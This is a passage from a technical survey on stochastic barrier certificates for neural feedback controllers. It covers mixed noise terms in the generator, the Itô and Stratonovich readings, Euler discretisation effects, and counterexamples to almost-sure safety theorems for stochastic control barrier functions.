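The trace includes the mixed second derivatives ∂²B/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, each multiplied by the covariance between the noises in states i and j. These terms vanish from the generator if every state has its own independent noise source. Otherwise they can be as large as the other terms.

Let B = (x₁ + x₂)², and let one source drive both states in the same direction with strength s. All four second derivatives of B equal 2, and all four entries of GGᵀ equal s². The noise term is therefore 4s², but a formula with only the diagonal terms gives 2s². If the source pushes the two states in opposite directions, the noise does not change x₁ + x₂ and the correct term is zero, but the diagonal formula still gives 2s². Leaving out the mixed terms can make a certificate too cautious or false. For B = x₁x₂, near a state where both coordinates are positive, the diagonal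 terms are zero, and a source that pushes both states in the same direction contributes s² through the mixed derivative alone.

Neustroev and colleagues write the generator in its diagonal form, which is enough for their two benchmarks. In their inverted pendulum, noise enters only one of the two equations, and in their two-dimensional geometric Brownian motion, each coordinate has its own noise source, scaled by 0.2 times that coordinate.

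*Training with Hard Constraints* gives the full double sum for the second-order term, but its appendix derives only the unmixed second derivatives of the neural certificate. In two of its examples, the Lorenz system and NASA's XV-15 tiltrotor, the equations show a single noise column driving all three states. If the column represents one shared noise source, the generator must include the mixed derivatives. If it is shorthand for three independent sources, the unmixed derivatives are enough, but the equations should show a diagonal matrix instead of a column.

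If B is convex and one noise source drives n states, the full noise term is at most n times its diagonal part. Software that does not compute mixed derivatives can therefore multiply the diagonal part by n and remain sound. The example above reaches this bound, with a full term of 4s² and a diagonal part of 2s². Neural certificates are rarely convex, however, and without convexity the diagonal part does not bound the full term.

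State-dependent noise makes the omission harder to notice because the correlation can change along a path. One system in Ghanbarpour and colleagues has a noise matrix with rows (0.2x₁, 0.1x₂) and (−0.1(x₁ + x₂), 0.2). The correlation between the noises in the two states is −0.95 at the centre of the initial set, (8, 2), and −0.6 at the centre of the unsafe set, (2, 2). For the banking aircraft, the covariance between the sideways and vertical pushes grows from zero in level flight to 0.43 times the variance of the lift in a 30-degree bank.

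### Reaching a goal before danger

Many neural controllers have a destination as well as states to avoid. A reach-avoid certificate bounds the probability that the system reaches a goal set before it enters the unsafe set. In the form that *Training with Hard Constraints* adapts from Neustroev and colleagues, it is a twice continuously differentiable function V on a bounded domain with

- V(x) ≥ 0 everywhere in the domain,
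- V(x) ≤ 1 at every initial state,
- V(x) ≥ ℓ at every unsafe state,
- LV(x) < 0 at every state outside the goal and unsafe sets.

The system then reaches the goal safely with probability at least 1 − 1/ℓ, so ℓ = 20 guarantees a probability of at least 0.95. Both papers write β for ℓ, but β already denotes the largest expected increase of B here.

The proof follows V until the path enters the goal or the unsafe set. Until then, V is a non-negative supermartingale that starts no higher than 1, so by Ville's inequality it reaches ℓ with probability at most 1/ℓ. The path cannot stay between the two sets forever, because LV is bounded above by a negative constant on that bounded region, and the expected value of V would eventually become negative. The path therefore reaches the goal with probability at least 1 − 1/ℓ. Because the safe set lies strictly inside the domain, a continuous path must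 cross unsafe states before leaving the domain, so V need not be defined outside it.

Dividing V by ℓ gives an ordinary barrier function with γ = 1/ℓ and β = 0. Under additive noise, β can be 0 because V need not decrease inside the goal. At the lowest point of V, the slope is zero and the curvature is not negative, so LV cannot be negative there and the goal has to contain that point. Neustroev and colleagues add a condition under which the system stays in the goal forever, which is a much stronger claim when the noise does not vanish in the goal.

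### Certificates with a growth rate

In discrete time, a barrier function that grows in proportion to itself gave the bound γρ^H. Ghanbarpour and colleagues develop the continuous version and let the rate vary with time. They call a function h a λ-supermartingale if

e^(−Λ(t)) h(xₜ), with Λ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ λ(s) ds,

is a supermartingale. It is enough that Lh ≤ λ(t)h at every state. Their example is dx = −0.5x dt − 0.2x dW with h = x². The drift contributes 2x · (−0.5x) = −x², and the noise contributes ½ · (0.2x)² · 2 = 0.04x². The generator of x² is therefore −0.96x², and λ = −0.96.

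The negative rate improves the bound at a single time far more than the bound over a whole period. Suppose this system starts at x = 0.2 and states with |x| ≥ 1 are unsafe. The probability that it is unsafe at time 5 is at most 0.04 × e^(−4.8), or about 0.0003, but the probability that it becomes unsafe at some time up to 5 is at most 0.04. The second bound multiplies h(x₀) by the largest value of e^Λ during the period, which is 1 because Λ starts at zero. The path may become unsafe early, before e^Λ has decayed much. A plot of the fixed-time bound against time, such as Ghanbarpour and colleagues give for each of their examples, therefore does not show the risk over the whole run.

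A positive λ is also useful because, with a constant rate, the probability of failure within time T is at most γe^(λT). The synthesis algorithm of Ghanbarpour and colleagues requires λ ≤ 0, so it excludes this case. They report controllers that stay safe for 10 time units with probability at least 0.95 for two systems with state-dependent noise: the one with the changing correlation and a predator–prey model whose noise is 0.2 times each population.

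### Noise that pulls every path to zero

Neustroev and colleagues describe an unstable plant that noise alone stabilises. Without noise it follows dx = ax dt and grows exponentially. A controller then injects noise in proportion to the state, which turns the loop into the geometric Brownian motion dx = ax dt + σx dW, with solution

x₀ exp((a − σ²/2)t + σWₜ).

Since W grows only like √t, the sign of a − σ²/2 determines the long-run behavior. With a = 0.4 and σ = 1, the exponent is −0.1 and paths tend to zero almost surely.

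The function x² fails as a certificate of this. Its generator is (2a + σ²)x² = 1.8x², so its mean grows although the paths shrink, as in the noisy discrete-time loop. Stoica and Yaesh (2024), in *Stochastic Antiresonance for Systems with Multiplicative Noise and Sector-Type Nonlinearities*, use powers |x|^p instead, for which

L|x|^p = p|x|^p (a + σ²(p − 1)/2).

This is negative when p is below 1 − 2a/σ², which here is 0.2.

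Such a certificate proves convergence but gives only a weak safety guarantee. At p = 0.2, the generator is zero, so |x|^0.2 stays constant on average. Each path either reaches |x| = 1 or tends to zero without reaching it. A loop that starts at x = 0.2 therefore has a probability of 0.2^0.2, or about 0.72, of entering the unsafe set |x| ≥ 1, even though every path eventually converges to zero. To reduce that probability to 5%, the loop would have to start within about 0.0000003 of the origin.

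Over a short time, x² gives a tighter bound than |x|^0.2. With λ = 1.8, it bounds the risk within one time unit by 0.04 × e^1.8, or about 0.24, while the exact value is 0.09. The bound exceeds 1 after about T = 1.8, so the choice of function depends on the horizon as well as the noise.

The powers of |x| that work also have an infinite slope at zero, while the theorems require two continuous derivatives. This is harmless along the solution's paths, which never reach zero. But in this example, any function with its minimum at zero and LB ≤ 0 nearby must rise from zero at least as steeply as a multiple of |x|^0.2. No smooth function does this, so a neural certificate with smooth activations cannot meet these conditions. A reach-avoid certificate avoids the problem if the goal contains a neighbourhood of zero.

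In several dimensions, Stoica and Yaesh consider dx = Ax dt + σx dW with a single noise source, and prove that the origin is stable if σ² exceeds the largest eigenvalue of A + Aᵀ. For an oscillator with slightly negative damping, that eigenvalue is 2.35, so σ = 2 suffices. They report that σ = 0.5 fails. Their condition is sufficient but not necessary, and here it is far from the true limit. Because the noise multiplies the whole state equally, the exact growth exponent is 0.05 − σ²/2, where 0.05 is the real part of the eigenvalues of A. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is −0.075, so the paths do converge. The trend takes about 45 seconds to exceed one standard deviation of the noise, so a shorter simulation can easily fail to show it.

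Stoica and Yaesh also treat plants with nonlinear feedback by adding an integral of the nonlinearity to the power function. They simulate a three-state chaotic system for 500 seconds, then switch on multiplicative noise with σ = 3, and the chaotic motion dies away.

### Two meanings of one equation

All of this assumes a particular definition of the term σx dW. A stochastic integral is a limit of sums in which each small increment of W multiplies a value of G. The limit depends on where in each interval G is evaluated, because x moves during the interval by an amount of order √dt that is correlated with the increment of W. For a smooth driving signal, the choice would make no difference. Volpe and Wehr (2015), in *Dynamical systems with multiplicative noise*, describe the choices with a number α between 0 and 1. Itô calculus evaluates G at the start of the interval (α = 0), and Stratonovich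 calculus at the midpoint (α = ½).

The Itô and Stratonovich readings of an equation differ by a drift term. In one dimension, evaluating G a fraction α of the way along the step replaces G(x) by approximately G(x) + αG′(x)G(x)dW. Multiplying the added term by dW and averaging gives αG(x)G′(x)dt. Stratonovich calculus uses α = ½, so a Stratonovich equation with drift f is the same as an Itô equation with drift f + ½GG′. If the noise is additive, G′ is zero and the two readings coincide, so work on additive noise can ignore the choice.

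For σx dW the extra drift is ½σ²x. It exactly cancels the −σ²/2 in the exponent, with these results for a = 0.4 and σ = 1:

| | Itô | Stratonovich |
|---|---|---|
| Drift in the equivalent Itô equation | 0.4x | 0.9x |
| Growth exponent of a typical path | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Growth rate of the mean of x² | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Powers of \|x\| that shrink on average | p < 0.2 | none |
| Probability of reaching 1 from 0.2 within one time unit | 0.09 | 0.19 |
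| Probability of ever reaching 1 from 0.2 | 0.72 | 1 |

This section uses the generator for Itô equations. If the engineer's model is a Stratonovich equation, a certificate that uses f as printed is a proof about a different system.

In several dimensions, the extra drift in state i is half the sum, over all states j and noise sources r, of Gⱼᵣ ∂Gᵢᵣ/∂xⱼ. It arises only if a noise source acts on a state that the strength of its own noise depends on. If turbulence depends on altitude but not on vertical speed, and gusts act only on vertical speed, the extra drift is zero and the Itô and Stratonovich interpretations agree.

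With control-dependent noise, the extra drift contains the derivative of the network. For the actuator with G = sπ(x), it is ½s²π(x)π′(x). For a linear controller u = −kx, this drift points away from the origin and halves the largest gain for which x² does not grow on average, from 2/s² to 1/s². At s = 0.5, the limit falls from 8 to 4. A verifier for the Stratonovich model must therefore bound both the network's output and its slope over each cell. The slope is undefined at the kinks of networks with rectified linear activations.

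### Which reading fits the physical system

Real noise has some memory, and ordinary calculus applies to such noise. Let ξ be a smooth random signal and consider dx/dt = (a + σξ)x. The solution is x₀ exp(at + σ∫ξ dt), with no −σ²/2 correction to a. As the memory of ξ shortens and ∫ξ dt approaches W, the solution approaches x₀ exp(at + σWₜ), the Stratonovich solution. The Wong–Zakai theorem generalises this calculation. *Wong-Zakai approximations for quasilinear systems of Itô's type stochastic differential equations* (2021) states that if straight segments between discrete times replace the path of W, the solutions converge to the Stratonovich solution as the spacing shrinks.

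The Stratonovich reading is therefore appropriate for wind whose correlation time is short compared with the time scale of the modelled motion but long compared with any delay or inertia that the model omits. *Parameter Estimation, Model Reduction and Quantum Filtering* (2009) recommends the usual practice of deriving the Stratonovich equation from the physics, converting it to Itô form, and calculating with that.

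In the gust example, the Stratonovich correction is small. Suppose that drag decelerates a drone at 0.05(V + w)² m/s², where V is its airspeed in calm air and w is a head-on gust with a standard deviation of 1 m/s and a correlation time of 0.1 seconds. At 10 m/s the correction is about +0.01 m/s², while the mean of the squared gust contributes −0.05 m/s². For this drag law, the size of the correction relative to the squared-gust term is twice the correlation time divided by the time the airspeed takes to respond, which here is one second. So when the correlation time is short enough to justify a Wiener process, the squared gust changes the mean drift more than the choice of calculus does.

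The choice of calculus matters more when the controller injects the noise. The example of Neustroev and colleagues relies on the Itô interpretation, which suits a digital controller that measures x, multiplies it by a fresh random number and holds the result until the next step. An analogue circuit that continuously multiplies x by physical noise would follow the Stratonovich equation, and the exponent would stay at +0.4 however strong the noise. *Stochastic Asymptotic Stabilizers for Deterministic Input-Affine Systems* (2011), which designs controllers that inject noise, uses Stratonovich integrals for this reason.

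*Dynamical Effects of Multiplicative Feedback on a Noisy System* (Pesce, McDaniel and colleagues, 2012) reports a change from Stratonovich to Itô behaviour in an electrical circuit. The circuit had a resistor and a capacitor with a relaxation time of 100 microseconds, and a multiplier scaled the driving noise by a function of the output voltage, with a feedback delay of 0.4 microseconds. When the noise had a correlation time of 1.1 microseconds, the output settled around 50 millivolts instead of zero, as the Stratonovich drift predicts. As the experimenters shortened the correlation time to 0.1 microseconds, the equilibrium moved back towards zero. The circuit followed Itô calculus when the noise was closer to white because, by the time the feedback arrived, the noise was no longer correlated with the earlier value that had caused it.

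Pesce and colleagues derive the formula

α = 0.5 / (1 + delay/memory),

and their measurements agree with it, including a second series in which they lengthened the delay to as much as 5.4 microseconds. Applied to the geometric Brownian motion above, whose exponent is α − 0.1, the formula implies that paths shrink only if the delay is more than four times the memory. A neural controller always has some delay between measurement and command, so control-dependent noise can fall anywhere between the two readings.

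Inertia has a similar effect, which matters when an engineer drops a fast state, such as the velocity of a light vehicle, to make the model small enough to verify. *Analysis of White Noise Limits for Stochastic Systems* proves that, for constant friction, the reduced equation is Stratonovich if the vehicle responds much faster than the noise changes, Itô if it responds much more slowly, and neither if the two timescales are comparable.

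*The Inertial Itô Drift and Its Applications to Particle Collision* (Cerrai, Flandoli and Xie, 2026) extends the result to friction and noise that both vary with position, in any number of dimensions. In one dimension with constant friction, the drift reduces to the formula of Pesce and colleagues, with the response time in place of the delay. When friction varies, another drift remains even in the Itô limit. Cerrai and colleagues identify it with turbophoresis, the tendency of heavy particles to collect in the calmer parts of a turbulent flow. An engineer who eliminates velocity from such a model and omits these drift terms would certify a model with the wrong average motion.

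When the delay and the memory are uncertain, a certificate can cover every case between Itô and Stratonovich. With one state and one noise source, the generator is LB + αGG′B′, which is linear in α. If it is at most β at α = 0 and α = ½, it is at most β for every value in between. The bound then holds for any fixed ratio of delay to memory, but the verifier must check each cell twice.

### What Euler steps change

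Much of the available software works in discrete time, so an engineer may first replace the differential equation with steps of length Δt:

x⁺ = x + f(x)Δt + G(x)√Δt w,

where w is standard Gaussian. This is the Euler–Maruyama method, one of the schemes that Higham (2001), in *An Algorithmic Introduction to Numerical Simulation of Stochastic Differential Equations*, teaches through short programs. Because it evaluates G at the start of each step, it follows Itô calculus. A Stratonovich model needs the drift ½GG′ added to f first. Smaller steps do not make up for leaving it out, since, as Volpe and Wehr show, the missing drift remains in the limit.

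Even with the right calculus, discretising a system changes its dynamics. Neustroev and colleagues illustrate this with additive noise. In the equation dx = −0.5x dt + dW, the effect of the initial state decays at a rate of 0.5, but in the Euler version with a step of 1 it decays at a rate of ln 2, or about 0.69. The long-run variance also rises from 1 to 1.33.

With multiplicative noise, a certificate for the discretised system can overstate the safety of the continuous one. For the geometric Brownian motion with a = 0.4 and σ = 1, an Euler step of Δt = 0.1 multiplies the state by 1.04 + 0.316w. The logarithm of this factor's absolute value averages −0.017 per step, or −0.17 per unit of time, so typical paths shrink faster than in continuous time, where the rate is −0.10. On average, the function |x|^0.25 grows in continuous time but shrinks by about 0.03% per Euler step, so it proves that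 the discretised loop, started from 0.2, has probability at least 0.33 of never reaching 1. This proof is correct for the discretised system, but the bound is false for the differential equation, where the probability is 0.28. Part of the difference arises because the discretised system exists only at the ends of the steps, while a continuous path can enter and leave the unsafe set in between.

A time step that is too long can also make a stable system look unstable. For dx = ax dt + σx dW, the expected value of x² shrinks in continuous time if 2a + σ² is negative. In the Euler version, it shrinks only if Δt is also below −(2a + σ²)/a². With a = −1, this limit is 2 without noise and 0.56 with σ = 1.2. Higham (2000), in *Mean-Square and Asymptotic Stability of the Stochastic Theta Method*, studies this test equation for a wider family of schemes and proves an extension of A-stability, the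 property that a scheme is stable at every step size whenever the equation is stable.

When G is constant, the Euler error along a single path shrinks in proportion to Δt, but when G varies with the state, it shrinks only like √Δt. The Milstein scheme restores the faster rate by adding ½GG′(w² − 1)Δt, a term with mean zero. However, *Numerical Stability Revisited* (Hudson, Helfert and Li, 2026) compares Euler–Maruyama and Milstein with two other schemes on a family of test equations and finds that lower-order schemes can outperform higher-order ones over a range of step sizes. Convergence rates also describe the error only as the step tends to zero. A certificate for the differential equation based on a discrete scheme would need an explicit bound on the error at the step actually used, including the error between steps, whereas a bound on the generator involves no time step.

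## Counterexamples: when safety for all time can and cannot be proved

Most of the bounds so far fall to zero as the horizon grows, but a few, such as the 0.96 for the loop with noise 0.1xw, hold for every horizon. With state-dependent noise, the probability of entering an unsafe region over an unbounded horizon can be less than 1 even if the size of the noise has no upper limit. Whether it is depends mainly on where the noise vanishes. Mathiesen and colleagues write that this probability is "trivially 1" when the noise is unbounded, which is correct for the additive noise they study.

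### When failure is certain

Let ε be the smallest probability, over all safe states, of leaving the safe set in one step. The probability of staying safe for n steps is then at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to zero if ε is positive. If the safe set is bounded and the noise is additive and Gaussian, ε is positive because the noise can move the state any distance in one step. For the loop x⁺ = 0.9x + 0.1w with safe set |x| ≤ 1, leaving in one step from x = 0 would take a disturbance of ten standard deviations. Usually smaller disturbances accumulate, and the loop leaves after roughly 100,000 steps on average.

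This argument requires a bounded safe set. If x⁺ = x + 1 + w with standard Gaussian w, and every x ≥ 0 is safe, the state drifts away from the unsafe region. Starting from x = 5, the probability that it ever goes below zero is less than 1 in 20,000.

State-dependent noise can make ε zero even on a bounded set. With noise of 0.1xw, leaving the set in one step takes a disturbance of 41 standard deviations from x = 0.2 and 491 from x = 0.02. The state approaches zero so quickly that the probabilities of leaving at each future step add up to a tiny total.

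Noise that vanishes at the boundary of the safe set helps much less in discrete time than in continuous time. Suppose the distance h to the boundary updates as h⁺ = h(1 + 0.5w), where w is standard normal. The state crosses the boundary whenever w < −2, which has probability 2.3% at any distance, so only 10% of runs stay safe for 100 steps. If the time step were 100 times shorter, the noise in each step would be 0.05h, and crossing in one step would require w < −20. In continuous time such a boundary can be impassable, because the path has to pass through every smaller distance on its way out and the noise is weaker at each of them. The rest of this section is about continuous time.

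### A theorem of almost-sure safety

To design a controller with a control barrier function, an engineer chooses a function h that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. At every moment the controller picks an input that satisfies an inequality on h. Without noise, the inequality can be dh/dt ≥ −h, so h shrinks no faster than e^(−t) and never reaches zero.

Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, extended this to stochastic differential equations in which the noise may depend on the state but not on the control. The generator Lh replaces the rate dh/dt, and the condition is Lh ≥ −h wherever h is positive. Clark called such an h a zero control barrier function and stated that any controller satisfying the condition keeps the system safe for all time with probability one.

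*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) shows that the theorem is false, using plain Brownian motion as a counterexample. Let dx = dW, let the safe set be x ≥ 0, and let h = x. Then Lh = 0, which is at least −h on the safe set, so the theorem implies that the path never becomes negative. But a Brownian path that starts at x = 1 reaches zero with probability 0.32 within one time unit, 0.92 within 100 time units, and 1 eventually.

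Even with a stabilising controller, the condition Lh ≥ −h does not guarantee safety for all time. Consider the loop dx = −x dt + σ dW with safe set |x| ≤ 1 and h = 1 − x². The generator gives Lh = 2x² − σ², which is at least −h at every safe state as long as σ ≤ 1. With σ = 0.5 and a start at x = 0, the loop still leaves the safe set after about 27 time units on average.

Clark's proof compares h with a simpler process U. It fixes a level θ no higher than the starting value of h. While h is below θ, U has the same noise as h and a drift of −θ, which is no greater than the drift of h. While h is above θ, U stays constant. Clark argues by induction over these alternating periods that U never exceeds h, and then bounds how far U can fall.

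The induction covers all time only if its periods add up to all time. Once a Brownian path touches θ, it crosses θ infinitely often in any time interval that follows, however short. For their counterexample, So and colleagues prove that the first, second and all later crossings almost surely happen at the same moment, so the induction never gets past that moment. The argument leaves out the local time, which measures how much the path lingers at θ. The correct bound is that h is at least U minus half the local time. For a Brownian path that starts at θ, half the local time averages 0.4√t after time t, which grows without limit.

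So and colleagues name five later papers that used the guarantee. Clark's own treatment of position limits also depends on it. Suppose a mass has position p and velocity v, the control and the noise both act on the velocity, and p must stay above zero. Clark's method replaces p with h₁ = p + v and requires Lh₁ ≥ −h₁. The controller u = −2v − p satisfies this with equality. This controller acts as a damped spring whose rest position is the safety limit, p = 0, so the noise keeps the mass moving back and forth across the limit.

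Over a finite horizon the condition does prove something. If Lh ≥ −kh, then e^(kt)h does not fall on average until the system leaves the safe set. If h is never above c, the probability of staying safe up to time T is therefore at least

(h(x₀)/c) e^(−kT).

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2021) state this bound in *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions*, although they print c instead of k in the exponent. For the stabilised loop with σ = 0.5, k can be 0.25, which gives a lower bound of 0.37 on the probability of staying safe for four time units from x = 0. The linear formula 1 − (γ + βT) with B = x² has reached zero by then.

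### The corrected condition

Clark's result for a second construction, the reciprocal control barrier function, still holds. This function B tends to infinity at the boundary, as 1/h does, and the controller must keep LB ≤ α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The original proof used the same faulty induction, and So and colleagues replace that proof with one based on local time.

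On a bounded safe set, where α(h) is at most some constant b, the ordinary barrier bound gives a shorter proof. Dividing B by a large number K gives a certificate that reaches 1 where B reaches K, so the probability of touching the boundary within time T is at most (B(x₀) + bT)/K. Since K can be arbitrarily large, that probability is zero for every T.

To see what this demands of h, write its motion as dh = μ̃ dt + σ̃ dW. Here μ̃ is Lh, and σ̃ = ∇h·G is the part of the noise that changes h. For B = 1/h, the requirement becomes the corrected condition of So and colleagues,

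μ̃ − σ̃²/h ≥ −h²α(h).

The term −σ̃²/h comes from the curvature of 1/h. If σ̃ is not zero at the boundary, this term tends to minus infinity there, so μ̃ has to grow without limit to compensate.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the control effort required with dx = (x + u)dt + σ dW and the safe set x < 1. Without noise, a control of about −1 is enough at the boundary. With noise, and with α(h) = h, the control must satisfy u ≤ h³ − x − σ²/h (the paper prints the last term as 2σ²/h). For σ = 0.1, the control can be at most about −2 at a distance of 0.01 from the boundary and about −101 at a distance of 0.0001. No actuator can meet this requirement all the way to the boundary. An ordinary neural network can't either, because a network with finite weights and continuous activations has bounded output on a bounded set.

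Wang and colleagues propose the milder condition Lh ≥ 0, which needs only moderate control but no longer guarantees safety with certainty. Ville's inequality, applied to c − h, then gives a probability of at least h(x₀)/c of staying safe for all time. Whether the condition can hold also depends on where the noise vanishes. At the highest point of h the slope is zero, so the control does not affect Lh there, and noise lowers h on average wherever h curves downwards. In the stabilised loop, Lh is −σ² at x = 0, so the condition fails. If the noise is σx dW instead, Lh is (2 − σ²)x², and the condition holds for any σ² up to 2.

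Nishimura and Hoshino (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, likewise treat the two aims separately. They give sufficient conditions for almost-sure safety and use another barrier function to estimate a probability. They also examine whether safety still holds when the diffusion coefficient changes.

### The ratio of drift to squared noise

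An unbounded drift is still not enough if it grows too slowly. So and colleagues study the case in which, near the boundary,

μ̃/σ̃² = c/hᵖ.

(The cited work uses γ for c.) If p is below 1 and σ̃ stays above some positive number, the path reaches the boundary with positive probability. It never reaches the boundary if p = 1 and c ≥ ½, or if p is above 1 and c is positive. If the network is bounded and noise crosses the boundary, then p = 0, so the neural feedback loop cannot be safe with probability one.

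The threshold of ½ comes from a function s(h) whose generator is zero. Such a function satisfies μ̃s′ + ½σ̃²s″ = 0, so for p = 1 its slope is h^(−2c). Because s neither rises nor falls on average, the probability of reaching a low level a before a high level b, starting from h₀, is

(s(b) − s(h₀)) / (s(b) − s(a)).

As a approaches zero, this tends to zero exactly when s(a) tends to minus infinity, which requires c ≥ ½. The table gives the results for a start at h = 0.5 with b = 1.

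| c | Probability of falling to 0.01 before rising to 1 | Probability of falling to 0.000001 | Probability of falling to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0 |

Brownian motion in several dimensions is a natural example. Wang and colleagues note that in d dimensions its distance h from the starting point has unit noise and a drift of (d − 1)/(2h), so c is (d − 1)/2. In two dimensions c is exactly ½, and the path never returns to its starting point but comes arbitrarily close to it. The same lemma's claim that h stays above some positive level is therefore too strong.

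The corrected condition forces c up to 1, which is twice what is needed. A logarithm does better than a reciprocal. With B = −ln h plus a constant, the bound LB ≤ k becomes

μ̃ ≥ σ̃²/(2h) − kh,

which halves the control required close to the boundary.

### Noise that vanishes at the boundary

When the noise across the boundary is proportional to the distance from it, σ̃ = sh, the correction σ̃²/h is s²h. This vanishes at the boundary, so no unbounded control is needed. The logarithmic condition becomes μ̃ ≥ (s²/2 − k)h, where k may be any constant. Clark's original condition, μ̃ ≥ −h, satisfies it with k = 1 + s²/2, so the refuted theorem is true for this kind of noise.

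Geometric Brownian motion, dX = aX dt + σX dW, is the simplest case, with h = X. Applying the generator to −ln X gives the constant σ²/2 − a, so X never reaches zero in finite time, even when a is negative. The corrected condition with 1/h fails to prove this when a < σ², because it is sufficient but not necessary. The ratio test does not show that the path reaches the boundary, even when c = a/σ² is below ½, because σ̃ is not bounded away from zero.

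A small amount of added noise can destroy this kind of safety. With a = 0.4 and σ = 1, paths tend to zero, but adding independent noise of any fixed size, however small, makes them certain to reach the unsafe set. An engineer who relies on vanishing noise therefore needs evidence that it vanishes completely, which it does not do in the Gates model of thruster error.

With actuator noise, pushing harder away from a nearby boundary can make the system more likely to hit it, contrary to the usual advice. If the control u acts directly on the distance h, with an error proportional to u, then dh = u dt + su dW. The left side of the corrected condition is u − s²u²/h, which is non-negative exactly when u lies between 0 and h/s². Above h/s², the noise term is larger than the push. For example, if s = 0.5 and the network pushes away from the boundary at a constant rate, starting from h = 0.1, the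 probability of ever hitting the boundary is 0.0003 at a rate of 0.1, 0.45 at a rate of 1 and 0.92 at a rate of 10.

If nothing else drives the state outwards, an engineer can make such a loop almost surely safe by multiplying the network's output by h. Drift and noise then both shrink in proportion to the distance to the boundary, and the logarithmic condition holds for any bounded network, trained or untrained. A constant wind towards the boundary would break the guarantee, because the control shrinks to zero at the boundary, where it is needed to counter the wind.

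### Noise along the boundary

Noise can also be strong at the boundary without pushing the state across it. The extra term in the corrected condition depends on the noise only through σ̃ = ∇h·G, which is zero when the noise pushes the state parallel to the boundary. For example, suppose an aircraft has a limit on its sideways speed. A sudden gain in lift does not change that speed in level flight, but it does when the aircraft is banked. Whether safety can be guaranteed for all time therefore depends on how the network banks the aircraft near the limit.

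Curved boundaries need one more check. Let the safe set be the disc ‖x‖ ≤ 1 in the plane, and let the noise push the state at right angles to its position vector with strength s‖x‖. With h = 1 − ‖x‖², σ̃ is zero everywhere. But each push follows the tangent, which leads slightly outside the circle, and in Itô calculus these small displacements add up to

d‖x‖² = s²‖x‖² dt.

The radius grows deterministically. For s = 0.5, a state that starts halfway to the edge leaves the disc after 5.5 time units. An inward drift of −kx with k ≥ s²/2 stops the growth, so a bounded controller is enough for almost-sure safety. Under the Stratonovich interpretation, the state stays at its initial radius without control.

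### Staying at a goal for ever

Besides the reach-avoid bound, Neustroev and colleagues give a lower bound on the probability that the system stays in its goal forever. Their function V must then fall on average inside the goal as well, except in an inner set where V is at most a. If V is at least b on the edge of the goal, the probability of staying is at least 1 − a/b. The theorem assumes that drift and noise are both zero at an equilibrium inside the goal, but in their inverted pendulum, the noise in the angular velocity has the same nonzero size in every state.

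The following objection is a direct calculation, not a published result. Return to the stabilised loop dx = −x dt + σ dW with σ = 0.5, let the goal be |x| ≤ 1, and take B = x². The generator is

LB = 0.25 − 2x²,

which is negative wherever x² is above 0.125. An inner set x² ≤ 0.15 therefore meets the requirement of decrease, with a = 0.15 and b = 1, and the formula gives a probability of 0.85 of staying for ever. The true probability is zero. Starting from x = 0, only about 2% of paths are still in the goal after 100 time units.

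The decrease outside the inner set brings the path back each time it leaves, but B can rise on average inside that set. The path therefore leaves repeatedly, and each excursion has some chance of reaching |x| = 1. Neustroev and colleagues apply a supermartingale inequality to this later period, when V need not be a supermartingale. Their pendulum example has the same problem. From any state in a bounded goal, constant noise can drive the angular velocity out within a second with at least some fixed positive probability, so the pendulum eventually leaves, and any claim that it has a positive probability of staying for ever is false.

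The theorem would still fail if the assumption about the equilibrium were enforced. Let dx = (x − x³)dt + 0.5x dW, so that drift and noise both vanish at zero, and let the goal be to keep |x| ≤ 2. With V = x², the generator is 2.25x² − 2x⁴, which is negative wherever x² > 1.125. Taking x² ≤ 1.2 as the inner set gives a = 1.2, b = 4 and a claimed safety probability of 0.7. But the equilibrium is unstable, and any path that starts away from zero keeps fluctuating and eventually leaves |x| ≤ 2.

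By contrast, their other benchmark is two-dimensional geometric Brownian motion. If the control pushes towards the origin, as they describe, the generator of ‖x‖² is −2.96‖x‖², which is never positive. If a path starts with ‖x‖² ≤ a, then ‖x‖² stays below b for ever with probability at least 1 − a/b. The stay guarantee is thus sound if V does not rise on average anywhere in the goal, including the inner set. This condition requires the noise at the lowest point of V to vanish or to act only in directions in which V is flat.

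No erratum appears to have been published. The closest thing to a reply is a June 2026 seminar talk, *The Treachery of Certificates*, in which Neustroev (2026) explains that V need not be a supermartingale after the system reaches its target, because the dynamics can make V increase again. Neustroev therefore freezes the process at that moment in the proof and derives only the probability of reaching the target safely. One of the talk's examples is a stable spiral with constant noise and V = ‖x‖², a two-dimensional version of the loop above. Neustroev calls confusing the certificate with the process "a common slip, even among practitioners", but does not discuss the stay guarantee. *Training with Hard Constraints* also keeps only the reach-avoid part of the theorem, which the objection does not affect.

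The usual bounds still hold when the path only has to stay in the goal for a finite time. In the stabilised loop, a path that has reached x² ≤ 0.15 stays in the goal for another T time units with probability at least 0.85e^(−0.25T). This bound is 0.66 for T = 1 and 0.31 for T = 4.

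## Replacing state-dependent noise with constant noise or new coordinates: when it is sound

Much of the available software accepts only additive noise, so an engineer whose noise varies with the state may try to change the model to fit the software. Such a change is sound if every certificate for the new model is also valid for the real system. The simplest change to try is replacing the noise at every state with the strongest noise found anywhere in the safe set.

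### A constant covariance that covers every state

Let Σ(x) = G(x)G(x)ᵀ be the covariance of the noise at state x, and let S be a constant covariance with at least as much variance as Σ(x) in every direction at every safe state, so that S − Σ(x) has no negative eigenvalue. If the noise is Gaussian and B is convex, replacing Σ(x) with S never lowers E[B(x⁺) | x].

The proof adds noise. Let X be the real noise at x, and let Y be independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and covariance S − Σ(x). The sum X + Y then has covariance S. For a fixed value of X, the extra noise Y leaves the mean where it was, and by Jensen's inequality a convex function can only rise on average when its argument spreads out around the same mean. Averaging over X gives

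E[B(f + X)] ≤ E[B(f + X + Y)].

The left side is the expectation for the real system, and the right side is the expectation that an additive-noise tool computes. A β large enough for the tool's model is therefore large enough for the real system.

Jourdain and Pagès (2024) give this argument in *Convex comparison of Gaussian mixtures* and prove the converse. If S has too little variance in some direction ξ, the inequality fails for the convex function (ξᵀx)².

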